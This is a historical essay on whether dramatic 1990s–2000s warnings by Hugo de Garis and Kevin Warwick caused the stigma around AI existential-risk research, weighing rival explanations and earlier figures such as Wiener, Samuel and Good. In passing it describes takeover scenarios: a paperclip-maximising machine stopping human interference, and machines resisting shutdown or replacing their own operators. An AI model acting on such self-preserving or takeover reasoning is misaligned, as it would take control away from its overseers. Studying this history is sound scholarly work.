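# Did sensational early warnings cause the stigma on AI existential risk?

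## The claim, its rivals, and what would count as evidence

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and in 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. For years before that, researchers risked looking like cranks if they raised the subject in earnest. One explanation for this stigma is that, from the 1990s, a handful of academics made the subject ridiculous by telling the public dramatic stories of machine takeover and war, and that more careful people later faced the same ridicule. There are at least four competing explanations.

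### The ideas and the people

Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces much of the thinking about AI risk to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and so on, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Many writers call it the singularity, a word they also use loosely for any radical break caused by accelerating technology. The resulting machine is usually called a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field.

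Good's argument does not guarantee that the machine's goals would suit us. The standard illustration is a superintelligence with the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interfered, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. This machine feels no hatred and does not wage war for its own sake, which is one way it differs from the machines in the films.

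Four people and two institutes recur in the history.

- Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2008), foretold a war later this century, with billions dead, over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects; he was an Australian-born AI researcher then directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China.
- Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University in England, argued that intelligent robots would take over the world, and had a doctor put a microchip under his skin.
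- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, devised the paperclip example and wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014); in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, to study AI and other large questions about humanity's prospects.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, later renamed MIRI) in 2000, at first to build a safe superintelligence and later to work on the dangers of one.

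### Stigma and disagreement

Stigma here means the social or career harm that comes from being associated with a subject, as distinct from disagreement with claims about it. In *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, the sociologist Bruce Link breaks stigma into components. People label a difference, attach an unflattering stereotype to the label, and separate "us" from "them"; the labeled people then lose status and suffer discrimination. All of this depends on power. A professor who thinks a student is a crank may decide whether that student has a career, while a student who thinks the same of a professor can do little harm. Link had much heavier burdens in mind than awkward conversations at conferences, and researchers can drop a topic, unlike patients with an illness. But the components are a useful checklist, because many reported cases of "stigma" against AI risk show clear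 stereotyping but little discrimination.

David Krueger's experience illustrates the social kind of stigma. He was already worried about human extinction when he began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls telling his labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", and everyone looking at him as though he were crazy. He writes that virtually everyone he raised the matter with in those early years mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. But when he defended the worry on his research group's mailing list, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of his supervisors, wrote eleven of the 66 replies, and Krueger went on to a doctorate. This account is one advocate's memory, written down more than a decade later.

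The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement alongside people who believed AI posed a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not believe this himself. He thought AI was a serious risk of the same order as pandemics and nuclear war, and had read the statement as saying that.

The two attitudes can also change separately over time. Krueger reports that by about 2016, researchers he met at conferences had mostly stopped mocking him and treated AI safety like any other research topic, although most of them still thought the danger too remote to worry about. He suspected that some of the politeness was the kind people show to a cult member. Counting sceptics is therefore a poor way to measure stigma. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London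 asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and that existential risk was not the chief concern of most. The question measured priorities, and a researcher who worries more about misinformation may still get on well with a colleague who worries about extinction.

### Five explanations

One contemporary account supports the case against the sensational professors. In 2000 the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures, a televised series for young people. Writing for the committee of Britain's largest AI society, Colton (2000) objected in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view in AI and that giving him such a platform endangered the public perception of science. He added that AI researchers refrained from long-term predictions in order to discourage people such as Warwick. If Colton described his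 colleagues correctly, Warwick's sensationalism gave them a reason to avoid discussing AI's long-term future.

The full claim also requires that researchers heard the warnings, thought badly of the person who gave them, extended that judgement to the subject, and then applied it to others who raised the subject soberly. Each step needs its own evidence. In *Hugo de Garis*, an undated profile, fellow AI researcher Goertzel mentions a computer scientist who asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". The question shows a low opinion of de Garis, but it does not show how the computer scientist would have received Bostrom. Goertzel himself doubted that there would ever be an artilect war but admired de Garis for facing large questions in public, so the warnings did not repel everyone who heard them.

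Another possibility is that the claims put scientists off the people who made them. Forecasts about machines that nobody knows how to build are close to unfalsifiable, meaning that almost no possible observation could show them to be false. Burden is sympathetic to the field but grants that its early ideas had neither the formal framework nor the observations to support such grand claims. He therefore thinks it reasonable that the astronomer Martin Rees placed two singularity writers, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Vinge feared the singularity and Kurzweil looked forward to it, which suggests that Rees was not objecting to pessimism.

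The outsider explanation is that scientists who met the argument on forums, in unfamiliar jargon and from people without credentials, judged it by who was making it. In the 2000s much of the discussion took place in online communities and at SIAI, which belonged to no university. Krueger first came across it in what he calls obscure corners of the internet. Members of those communities knew they could seem strange to outsiders. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a 2010 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that only long acquaintance with the site had persuaded them that most people there were sane.

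Films and the press are another possible cause of the stigma. Decades of films about killer robots, especially *The Terminator* (1984), may have taught people to treat the whole subject as fiction, and newspapers that illustrated stories about AI risk with a metal skull would have reinforced that view. Krueger remembers Bengio saying, after the publicity around *Superintelligence*, that the reported concerns arose because people "read too much science fiction".

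The last explanation is that most researchers expected human-level AI to take a very long time. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Long timelines explain very well why researchers disagreed and why few people chose to work on the problem, but they explain the ridicule less well. Astronomers study the death of the Sun without embarrassment, so remoteness alone does not make a subject disreputable, and researchers may have found the urgency of the worry foolish.

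These explanations can combine, and in the case of the sensational professors they clearly did. A dramatic professor supplies the press with its Terminator story and gets an audience in return. Colton complained about Warwick's prediction together with a tale that had sold well "from War of the Worlds to Terminator". De Garis reduced the quarrel over artilects to a slogan about whether we build gods or our "potential exterminators", and Danaylov (2012) published an interview with him, *Hugo de Garis on AI*, under a title that gave the choice as gods or Terminators. Long timelines also make a claim harder to test, and a subject that universities neglect is left to amateurs. Support for one explanation therefore does not refute the others.

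They do differ in what one should expect to find if each were the main cause:

| Main cause | Timing of the stigma | Reasons sceptics give | Who is shunned | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational warnings | Little before the mid-1990s; rises as the warnings spread | Embarrassment about de Garis, Warwick or "prophets of doom" | The dramatic professors, then sober people who raise the same subject | Sober spokesmen replace them, or memory of them fades |
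| Untestable claims | As old as the claims, whoever makes them | No experiment, no theory, "philosophy" or religion | Optimists about the singularity as much as pessimists | Experiments, or dangerous behaviour in real systems |
| Outsider and forum origins | Grows with SIAI and the forums after 2000 | Lack of credentials, jargon, cultishness | Amateurs and their associates; established professors escape | Professors, journals and conferences take the subject up |
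| Terminator-style coverage | Present since the films; rises with each wave of press attention | Science fiction, hype, a misled public | Anyone the press quotes, however careful | More accurate reporting |
| Long timelines | Present while human-level AI looks remote | Premature; other problems are more pressing | Anyone who treats the matter as urgent | Rapid progress in AI |

Timing is the hardest test for the sensationalism explanation, because most of the warnings in question date from 1995 to 2009 and cannot have caused any earlier ridicule. In the column on who is shunned, a single case can count against an explanation. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013. If the stigma came only from the warnings' outsider origins, his colleagues should have listened. Krueger recalls that the deep-learning researchers around him instead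 dismissed Russell as a relic of old-fashioned AI. A defender of the outsider explanation could answer that these researchers saw Russell as an outsider too, though the word then loses much of its meaning.

The last column is less useful than it appears because several of the supposed cures arrived together. After 2012, AI improved quickly, professors joined the cause, conferences held safety workshops, and laboratories began to run relevant experiments, all within a few years. We therefore cannot tell which of them worked just from the fact that the stigma weakened.

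### Starting, deepening and prolonging

Whether the warnings caused the stigma depends on what would have happened without them. If de Garis and Warwick had done their research but never spoken to a journalist about the fate of humanity, would Krueger's labmates in 2013 have looked at him any differently? Nobody can observe the answer, but there is indirect evidence: opinion before the warnings, opinion among researchers who never heard them, and what happened in other fields where scientists made alarming predictions.

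"Caused" can mean at least three things here, and each requires different evidence. The first is that the warnings started the stigma, which would mean that the subject was respectable, or at least neutral, beforehand and would have stayed so without them. Showing this requires evidence of opinion before the mid-1990s that distinguishes neglect from contempt. In 1965 Good remarked that his point was seldom made outside science fiction. The association with fiction is therefore thirty years older than de Garis's warnings, but scientists can ignore a topic without punishing people for discussing it.

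The warnings deepened the stigma if it already existed and they made it harsher or spread it to more people. Evidence for this would be a change in tone after the warnings, or a difference between researchers who had heard them and those who had not. The warnings prolonged the stigma if it would have faded sooner without them. Evidence for that would be people in the 2010s still bringing up de Garis or Warwick, or still reacting to the type they represented, while the other causes were weakening.

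The warnings may have deepened the stigma without starting it. They may also have influenced people at the time without changing the outcome. If untestable claims and long timelines were enough by themselves to make the subject disreputable, the stigma would have arisen without de Garis, even if his television appearances made many researchers wince.

### What sceptics' own reasons can show

Researchers' own statements are the obvious place to look for why they shunned the subject. When a sceptic names Warwick, as Colton did, that directly supports the sensationalism explanation. If a large body of sceptical writing hardly mentions either professor, that is some evidence against it.

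But the reasons people publish usually explain why they disagree with a claim, and seldom why they ridicule it. People also prefer reasons that reflect well on them. A writer would rather publish "the claim is untestable" than "I do not want my colleagues to think I am like de Garis", and may not realise that an old television programme influenced their first impression. Published objections therefore probably overstate the role of untestable claims and long timelines, and understate the role of embarrassment.

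People's stated reasons can also conceal their interests. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reports that senior researchers worried that a publication on malevolent AI could harm the field's development and funding, a concern separate from whether the risk is real. The AI researcher Thomas Dietterich, himself a sceptic, told VentureBeat that organisations warning of existential risk raise money by convincing donors of the danger, while researchers like him raise it by convincing agencies and companies of the benefits.

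Stated reasons also change while the conclusion stays the same. Krueger observes that he used to hear that real AI was too far off to worry about, and now hears that AI is all hype and the talk of extinction is a corporate scam. This shift is weak evidence that neither objection was the real source of the resistance, because the people who call AI hype today may not be the people who spoke of distant timelines ten years ago, and circumstances have changed enough to justify a new objection. Still, a sceptic's stated reason is better evidence of what caused their scepticism if they gave it at the time, gave it against their own interests, or changed their mind once it no longer applied.

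## What de Garis and Warwick said, and who heard them

De Garis made his case to other AI researchers years before he made it to television viewers. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), which he wrote as a doctoral student in Brussels, he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within a generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He expected global politics to then center on which species was to be dominant, and he called for a world conference on the question. The paper was the first article in *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989) of AI Magazine, the magazine of the main American AI society. The paper's abstract doesn't mention a war or a death toll.

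De Garis's predictions grew more dramatic over the next decade. In a philosophy essay from the same spring, he already described two hostile camps and a conflict on a "military scale". He suggested that shipping the machine-builders to a distant planet might avoid the conflict, though he doubted that politicians would think even this safe. By 1997 he had made the escape into space part of the war. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) summarised a Wired interview in which de Garis said that the builders would flee the Earth and their opponents would pursue them to destroy them. By 2001 de Garis was writing that he lay awake looking for a way to avoid billions of deaths and could not find one.

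### The calculation

De Garis made the argument most compactly in the 2008 conference paper. He started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, and extended it until a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand has about a trillion trillion (10²⁴) atoms. If each atom can flip between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second), the object makes 10³⁹ flips a second, which de Garis rounded up to 10⁴⁰. He estimated the brain's rate at 10¹⁶ bits a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by ten thousand connections each and ten bits a second per connection. An artilect could be larger than a handheld object, so he also gave a figure for one the size of an asteroid.

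| | Bit flips per second | Ratio to the human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The hardware assumptions are easier to check. In 2020, ordinary memory chips still used a great many atoms for each bit. De Garis knew that circuits as dense as he predicted would get hot enough to explode, so he relied on reversible computing, in which circuits never erase information and so need not give off heat. But the known designs for such circuits save energy by running slowly, and he needed his to run far faster than any existing chip.

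He also confused the total number of operations with the speed of thought. In the 2001 version of his book, de Garis calculated that an electronic mind working a million times faster than ours could finish a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds, and that an asteroid that spread the work over its whole bulk could do it in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less. Light travels about a third of a millimetre in a picosecond, so the asteroid's different parts could not exchange a single message in that time. De Garis had explained earlier in the book that chips get faster as they shrink because no signal can outrun light.

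These mistakes do little damage to his conclusion. Even with fifteen zeros removed from its speed, the hand-held machine would still flip bits a billion times faster than the brain. The weak step is the next one, from raw speed to intelligence, and de Garis half conceded it. He wrote in 2008 that the best supercomputers already came close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but were still far from intelligent by human standards. The missing ingredient was knowledge of how the brain uses its circuits. He thought molecule-sized robots would provide it by exploring the brain, and engineers would quickly build it into artilects. The only ingredient that concerned intelligence therefore depended on a science and a technology that did not exist.

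Colleagues had already accused de Garis of treating computing capacity as if it were intelligence. He replied in 2001 that evolution had produced intelligent beings, so it can be done, and science would sooner or later copy the method. This is a fair answer to the claim that machine intelligence is impossible, but the human brain shows only that human-level intelligence is possible. It does not follow that 10³⁶ times as many operations would make a mind 10³⁶ times as intelligent. Doubling a chess program's computing speed does not make it play twice as well, because each further move it looks ahead multiplies the positions it has to examine. It is also unclear what "10³⁶ times as intelligent" would mean, though de Garis hoped that a future "intelligence theory" would provide a scale. Computing power has since turned out to matter a great deal in AI, but de Garis presented an argument that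 vastly superior machines might be possible as if it proved that they were.

### The war

De Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build these machines. The Cosmists are in favour, and regard artilects as the next step in evolution. The Terrans are opposed, because artilects might come to see humans as pests. The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. De Garis thought the Cyborgs would make matters worse, because if a mother put a grain of advanced circuitry into her baby's brain, the Terrans would see the baby as an artilect in human disguise.

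War follows because the Terrans can no longer win once artilects exist, so they have to strike first. They would consider a few million Cosmist deaths acceptable if it meant that billions of people survived. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too and will arm themselves. Meanwhile the United States and China cannot stop building, because each fears the other's robot soldiers.

Parts of this are sensible. Fear of a first strike can start wars, and the rivalry between the two countries was a good guess. But several governments have had similar reasons to attack a rival's early nuclear programme, and they have mostly held back.

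De Garis's evidence that people would divide so bitterly came from his own lectures, where he asked audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He had at first expected about one in ten to say yes, but the votes split between 40/60 and 60/40. He did not say how many people voted, and people who attend a lecture about godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity. A show of hands also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their views.

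De Garis based his death toll, which he called "gigadeath", on a graph with four points: one million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second World War, and billions in the artilect war. The last point is the forecast itself, and the result of extrapolating from the other three depends on the curve. If we date the Napoleonic Wars to about 1810 and the Second World War to 1942, and extend the trend to 2090, a straight line gives between 100 and 210 million deaths. An exponential curve gives between 4 and 17 billion, and the upper figure is about twice the number of people now alive.

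De Garis also chose which wars to include. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed some 20 million people by common estimates, as many as he gave for the First World War half a century later, and no war since 1945 has come near the death toll of the Second World War. With these wars on the graph, the rise looks far less regular. Even a perfect curve could only be used to estimate how many people a major war late in this century would kill, and would be no reason to expect such a war, least of all one about artilects.

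### A builder's warning

De Garis wanted somebody to build the machines. In 2001 he described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He warned people so that humanity could choose whether to build them, and continued his own work because he thought dangerous machines were still more than 30 or 40 years away. To explain his sympathies, he imagined a visitor to Earth three billion years ago who alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. This would spare the bacteria a great deal of trouble, but Beethoven would never exist. He thought that never building artilects would be a similar loss, even though building them might kill billions of people.

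Goertzel compared de Garis with Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, two technologists who had warned the public about certain technologies while working on different ones. De Garis, by contrast, was building the technology he warned about. A researcher who heard him speak might well have concluded that people who took up the subject were partly drawn to the catastrophe.

His account of the danger also differs from the later one, in which a machine destroys us while pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly. The two accounts overlap. In an undated interview with Bayley for Vice, de Garis rejected the Terminator scenario of humans against machines, and suggested that artilects might remove the oxygen from the air because it was bad for their circuits. They would kill us inadvertently, as we kill bacteria by walking on a carpet. Bostrom's paperclip-maker could do the same, but it has a fixed goal,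 from which we can roughly predict what it would do. De Garis thought artilects would keep experimenting on themselves, so we could not rely on any moral code we gave them to last, and could never be sure of their attitude to us.

This changes what people can do about the risk. If de Garis was right, the only real choice is whether to build artilects. The later argument leaves a technical problem to work on, which is how to choose a machine's goals and make it keep them. In de Garis's forecast, humans also cause most of the deaths, before the artilects have done anything. Ridiculing the artilect war therefore doesn't answer the argument about goals, though someone who hasn't looked closely could easily confuse the two.

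Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). De Garis's own language supports this reading. He called Cosmism a "scientist's religion", wrote about building immortal gods and about his own "religious awe", and predicted a final war between two irreconcilable camps. The parallel is incomplete, because in most religious apocalypses the faithful know they will win, and de Garis had no such certainty. The resemblance to religion does not make his forecast false, but it could have put scientists off, even those with no strong opinion about how soon intelligent machines would arrive.

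### Warwick, Joy and Moravec

Warwick reached a similar conclusion in *March of the Machines* (1997), though with smaller numbers and no war between humans. He thought machines would become more intelligent than humans and nobody would be able to stop it, because businesses automate to save money and armies give their weapons more independence when rival armies do. The machines would not need to want power at first. Some would alter themselves, and any that acquired a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being switched off. Machines could also enlarge their minds almost without limit and spread into space, and humans would soon be "merely an insignificant historical dot".

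The point about survival is the best part of the argument. It doesn't depend on gods or asteroids, but it does assume that machines can already alter themselves without our permission, which is a large part of what Warwick had to prove. According to the publisher's blurb, robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years, and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years. "Brain power" is as unreliable a measure of intelligence here as bit flips are in de Garis, since a robot with as many artificial neurons as a bee can't necessarily find its way back to a hive.

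In a New Scientist review, Don Braben complained that Warwick never said exactly what he meant by intelligence. John Durant, reviewing for the New Statesman, could not tell how seriously Warwick meant his claim that the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after first showing him who was the better player. Durant also wondered why Warwick kept doing research in cybernetics if he expected robots to take over.

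Other prominent technologists made equally dramatic predictions. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines would succeed us, and he regarded them as our offspring. Finney noted that Moravec expected machines in space to leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured, which made his story calmer than de Garis's. Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and cited the atomic scientists as proof that researchers must take personal responsibility for what they make.

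Joy and Moravec make it harder to blame de Garis and Warwick. A researcher in 2005 who thought of machine takeover as a subject for excitable prophets might have had any of the four in mind. Joy was a successful engineer who did not need the attention, so if researchers shunned the subject after reading him too, they were probably objecting to the claim more than to anyone's showmanship.

### The audience

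De Garis sought publicity deliberately and was good at getting it. In the 1980s he had campaigned for what he called men's liberation, and by his own count appeared in the media over 150 times in half a dozen countries. He wrote in 2001 that this had taught him that he could push a new ideology to the media, and that the best way to spread the artilect debate would be a Hollywood blockbuster. His main appearances reached quite different people:

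| Date | Where | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | AI Magazine | AI researchers, especially in America |
| 1990 | *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* | Academic philosophers |
| 1996 | Technical paper on his artificial brain | Specialists in his own field |
| 1997 | Two pieces in Wired | Technology enthusiasts |
| 2000 | Discovery Channel | Television viewers |
| 2005 | *The Artilect War*, from ETC Publications | Readers already interested in the subject |
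| By 2008 | BBC Horizon, in debate with Kurzweil | Mostly British television viewers |
| 2008 | Conference on human-level AI | Researchers with the same ambition |

He gave no viewing figures or sales for any of these. A small press in California published the book, after a literary agent had called an earlier draft "fantastical" and hard to sell. Citation counts would help little, because a researcher embarrassed by a television programme does not cite it.

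The best evidence that researchers outside Britain encountered these warnings comes from two of de Garis's publications. AI Magazine published his argument in the summer of 1989. His 1996 paper was about electronics, but he predicted in its abstract that humans would face artilects built from asteroids late in the twenty-first century, so engineers who read it for the circuits also saw the prediction. The colleagues who told him that speed was not intelligence had evidently heard the argument too. An American or European researcher active in the 1990s could easily have come across de Garis, and one who worked on evolving circuits almost certainly did.

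Much of the other publicity is hard to attribute to one person. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) collected arguments against a robot takeover because the idea had received so much coverage in the national press of many countries, on television and radio, and in magazines such as Scientific American. He called the idea silly and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. This is good evidence that the idea had spread widely by 2000, but weaker evidence about de Garis, since Moravec and Warwick were making similar claims at the same time.

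Warwick's fame was more concentrated in Britain. He gave the Royal Institution lectures that annoyed the AI society, and in 2000 he appeared at the Edinburgh Book Festival with the American feminist Andrea Dworkin. *Slaves of the machines* (Times Higher Education, 2000) reports that she directed a "mad scientist" remark at him. In 2004 an American university press issued *March of the Machines* in paperback with a milder subtitle, "The Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence", in place of "Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World".

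British researchers still remembered Warwick in 2015. In March of that year, Mark Bishop, who had worked with him at Reading, wrote an essay replying to Stephen Hawking's warning that superior machines would supersede humans. Bishop said such predictions were nothing new and gave Warwick's *March of the Machines* as his example. We would expect replies like this if the old warnings had prolonged the stigma, but a former colleague is more likely than most to remember the book.

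Exposure sometimes harmed de Garis's reputation directly. He tried to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher, to write a book on the ethics of artilects. By de Garis's account, Singer replied that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". Futurists still associated him with his warnings in 2012, when Danaylov introduced him as best known for his "doomsday book". But there is no sign that any of Krueger's labmates in 2013 had heard of de Garis, who had retired three years earlier. If his warnings influenced them at all, it was probably through older researchers who had passed on their distaste without explaining where it came from.

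### The missing brain

De Garis also lost credibility by announcing in 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most neural network researchers were then working with tens or hundreds of units, which are simple components loosely modelled on brain cells. He recalled that people laughed at him. He planned to evolve the brain's circuits. A special computer would generate random circuits, measure how well each one did a small task such as detecting a moving line, and breed new circuits from the best ones with random changes. Engineers would then connect tens of thousands of the finished circuits by hand.

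By 2001 de Garis had the computer, and four had been built. Each could evolve a circuit of about a thousand neurons in seconds and handle some 75 million neurons in all. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001), written with Michael Korkin, the engineer who had built the machines, described a brain of that size for a robot kitten. De Garis thought that missing the target by a factor of thirteen was "not bad". But although the computer could hold 75 million neurons, nobody had yet designed a brain to put in it. His team was still testing circuits one at a time, and some failed to evolve. He admitted that he had no artificial brain to show and that journalists were growing impatient. His laboratory in Brussels went bankrupt that year. In 2008 he began again in China, with a four-year plan for a brain of 15,000 circuits, and he retired in 2010.

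The laughter in 1993 was about an engineering promise. When Goertzel's colleague asked whether de Garis was truly insane, the colleague may have been thinking of the artilect war, the billion neurons, or de Garis's habit of denouncing Japan, where he had worked for eight years, as feudal and fascist. So we cannot attribute every low opinion of de Garis to his warnings. De Garis hoped that his standing as a brain builder would lend weight to those warnings. He added that others would succeed even if he failed, but a missed deadline reflected badly on him as a forecaster.

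Warwick's robot with the brain power of a cat did not arrive on time either. In 2014 Martin Robbins, writing for Vice, quoted Warwick's timetable as an example of the extravagant claims that had been damaging the reputation of robots for decades. Someone who remembers such promises has a reason to distrust the next professor who makes a prediction about robots, even if the prediction doesn't involve any deaths.

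## How AI researchers reacted before and after the sensational warnings

If de Garis and Warwick started the stigma, earlier warnings about intelligent machines should have met with curiosity, indifference or ordinary disagreement. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning is a good test because he was clearly not an amateur. He was a professor of mathematics at MIT, his book *Cybernetics* had named a new field, and he published the warning in *Science*.

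### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. His main example was a checkers program that learned from its earlier games and could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also worried that a fast machine could do damage before people understood what it was doing and could correct it. He thought the machine takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines became more capable.

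Some of Wiener's examples anticipate the paperclip-maker. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realised he should stop it. A machine that had learned from war games might win a real war by the games' scoring system even as the country was destroyed. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. In one story, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son.

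Wiener complained that many people had already "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He attributed this attitude to the general public, so his complaint is weak evidence of what his colleagues thought.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

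Most of Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's examples. The bottle factory needs no will of its own to cause trouble, because it does so by following its owner's instructions. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also compatible with the later argument about goals, since a machine told to make paperclips could infer from that instruction that it should stop people interfering. But Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and apart from the remark about magic, his reply was ordinary disagreement, argued in the same journal.

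His later comments were less polite. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that Samuel scoffed at the idea of a machine with a will of its own. Samuel granted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of us, but he thought anyone building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

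In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on an older, calmer paper by Wiener. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised the paper as level-headed and added that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In a fragment filed with his letter to Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that people who followed Wiener's view were doing science and civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings. A fuller version of the comments omits this sentence but keeps the remark about paranoia.

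These drafts are by one man and may never have been published. Still, the word "paranoid" attacks the person rather than his argument, and the fragment extends the complaint from Wiener to anyone who shared his view. The sensationalism explanation requires a similar sequence, in which contempt for someone who gives dramatic warnings spreads to others who raise the subject. This example, with Wiener giving the warnings, predates de Garis's article in AI Magazine by eight years.

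Samuel's contempt did not visibly harm Wiener. Wiener first gave the 1960 warning as a lecture at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and journalists kept asking for his opinion. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a press interview, introduced him as a "noted scientist", although its first question was whether computers with humanlike brains were just science fiction. In the accompanying article, another scientist, Fano, compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands.

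Wiener could be counted as the first sensational professor, since he wrote about push-button war and magic talismans. That would fit the idea that alarming language causes contempt, but it would also mean that the stigma began about thirty years earlier, before de Garis and Warwick gave their warnings.

The idea that sensational warnings caused the stigma also doesn't easily explain why a more cautious warning from the same period was still mildly mocked. David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, wrote in *Science* that people would hand computers decisions they did not know how to specify, and that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge, but they did not predict a takeover. According to Burck, some computer people complained that the pair must think computer owners were "vastly stupid" or bent on self-destruction.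 Burck himself thought their case was one-sided but their point was valid.

### The neglect of Good

I. J. Good's warnings attracted much less attention. In 1959 he wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring about a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he argued that we could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Yudkowsky founded SIAI twenty years after that date, in 2000.

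AI researchers could only be embarrassed by the idea of AI catastrophe if they had come across it. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, lists Good's warnings alongside a few academic works and many novels. When a reader complained that it ignored the sceptics, its compiler asked who had criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion before 1993. The reader named nobody and replied that people don't bother to criticise a hypothesis until it becomes popular.

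Samuel's view at least partly answers the compiler's question. He told Fortune in 1964 that programs would one day instruct a machine to design and build a second, more powerful one. But he insisted that a person would first have to show the machine how, and that people would stay in control because showing it would require them to understand more. Samuel accepted much of Good's mechanism but rejected the conclusion, a year before Good published his best-known paper. His objection was about who would be in control and had nothing to do with anyone's showmanship.

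Good also gave dates, which Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | Between about 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines as able as the baby Newton, then an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not before the end of the century |
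| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

He hedged his first forecast by adding that the job might take more than a century. Even so, a researcher who looked him up in 2005 would have found a brilliant statistician who had repeatedly postponed his predicted date and still been wrong. Someone inclined to dismiss the intelligence explosion could have done so on this record alone.

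### Failed forecasts and AI winters

Other researchers also made optimistic predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser thinks later writers have exaggerated the optimism of those years, and a 1972 survey supports him. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years.

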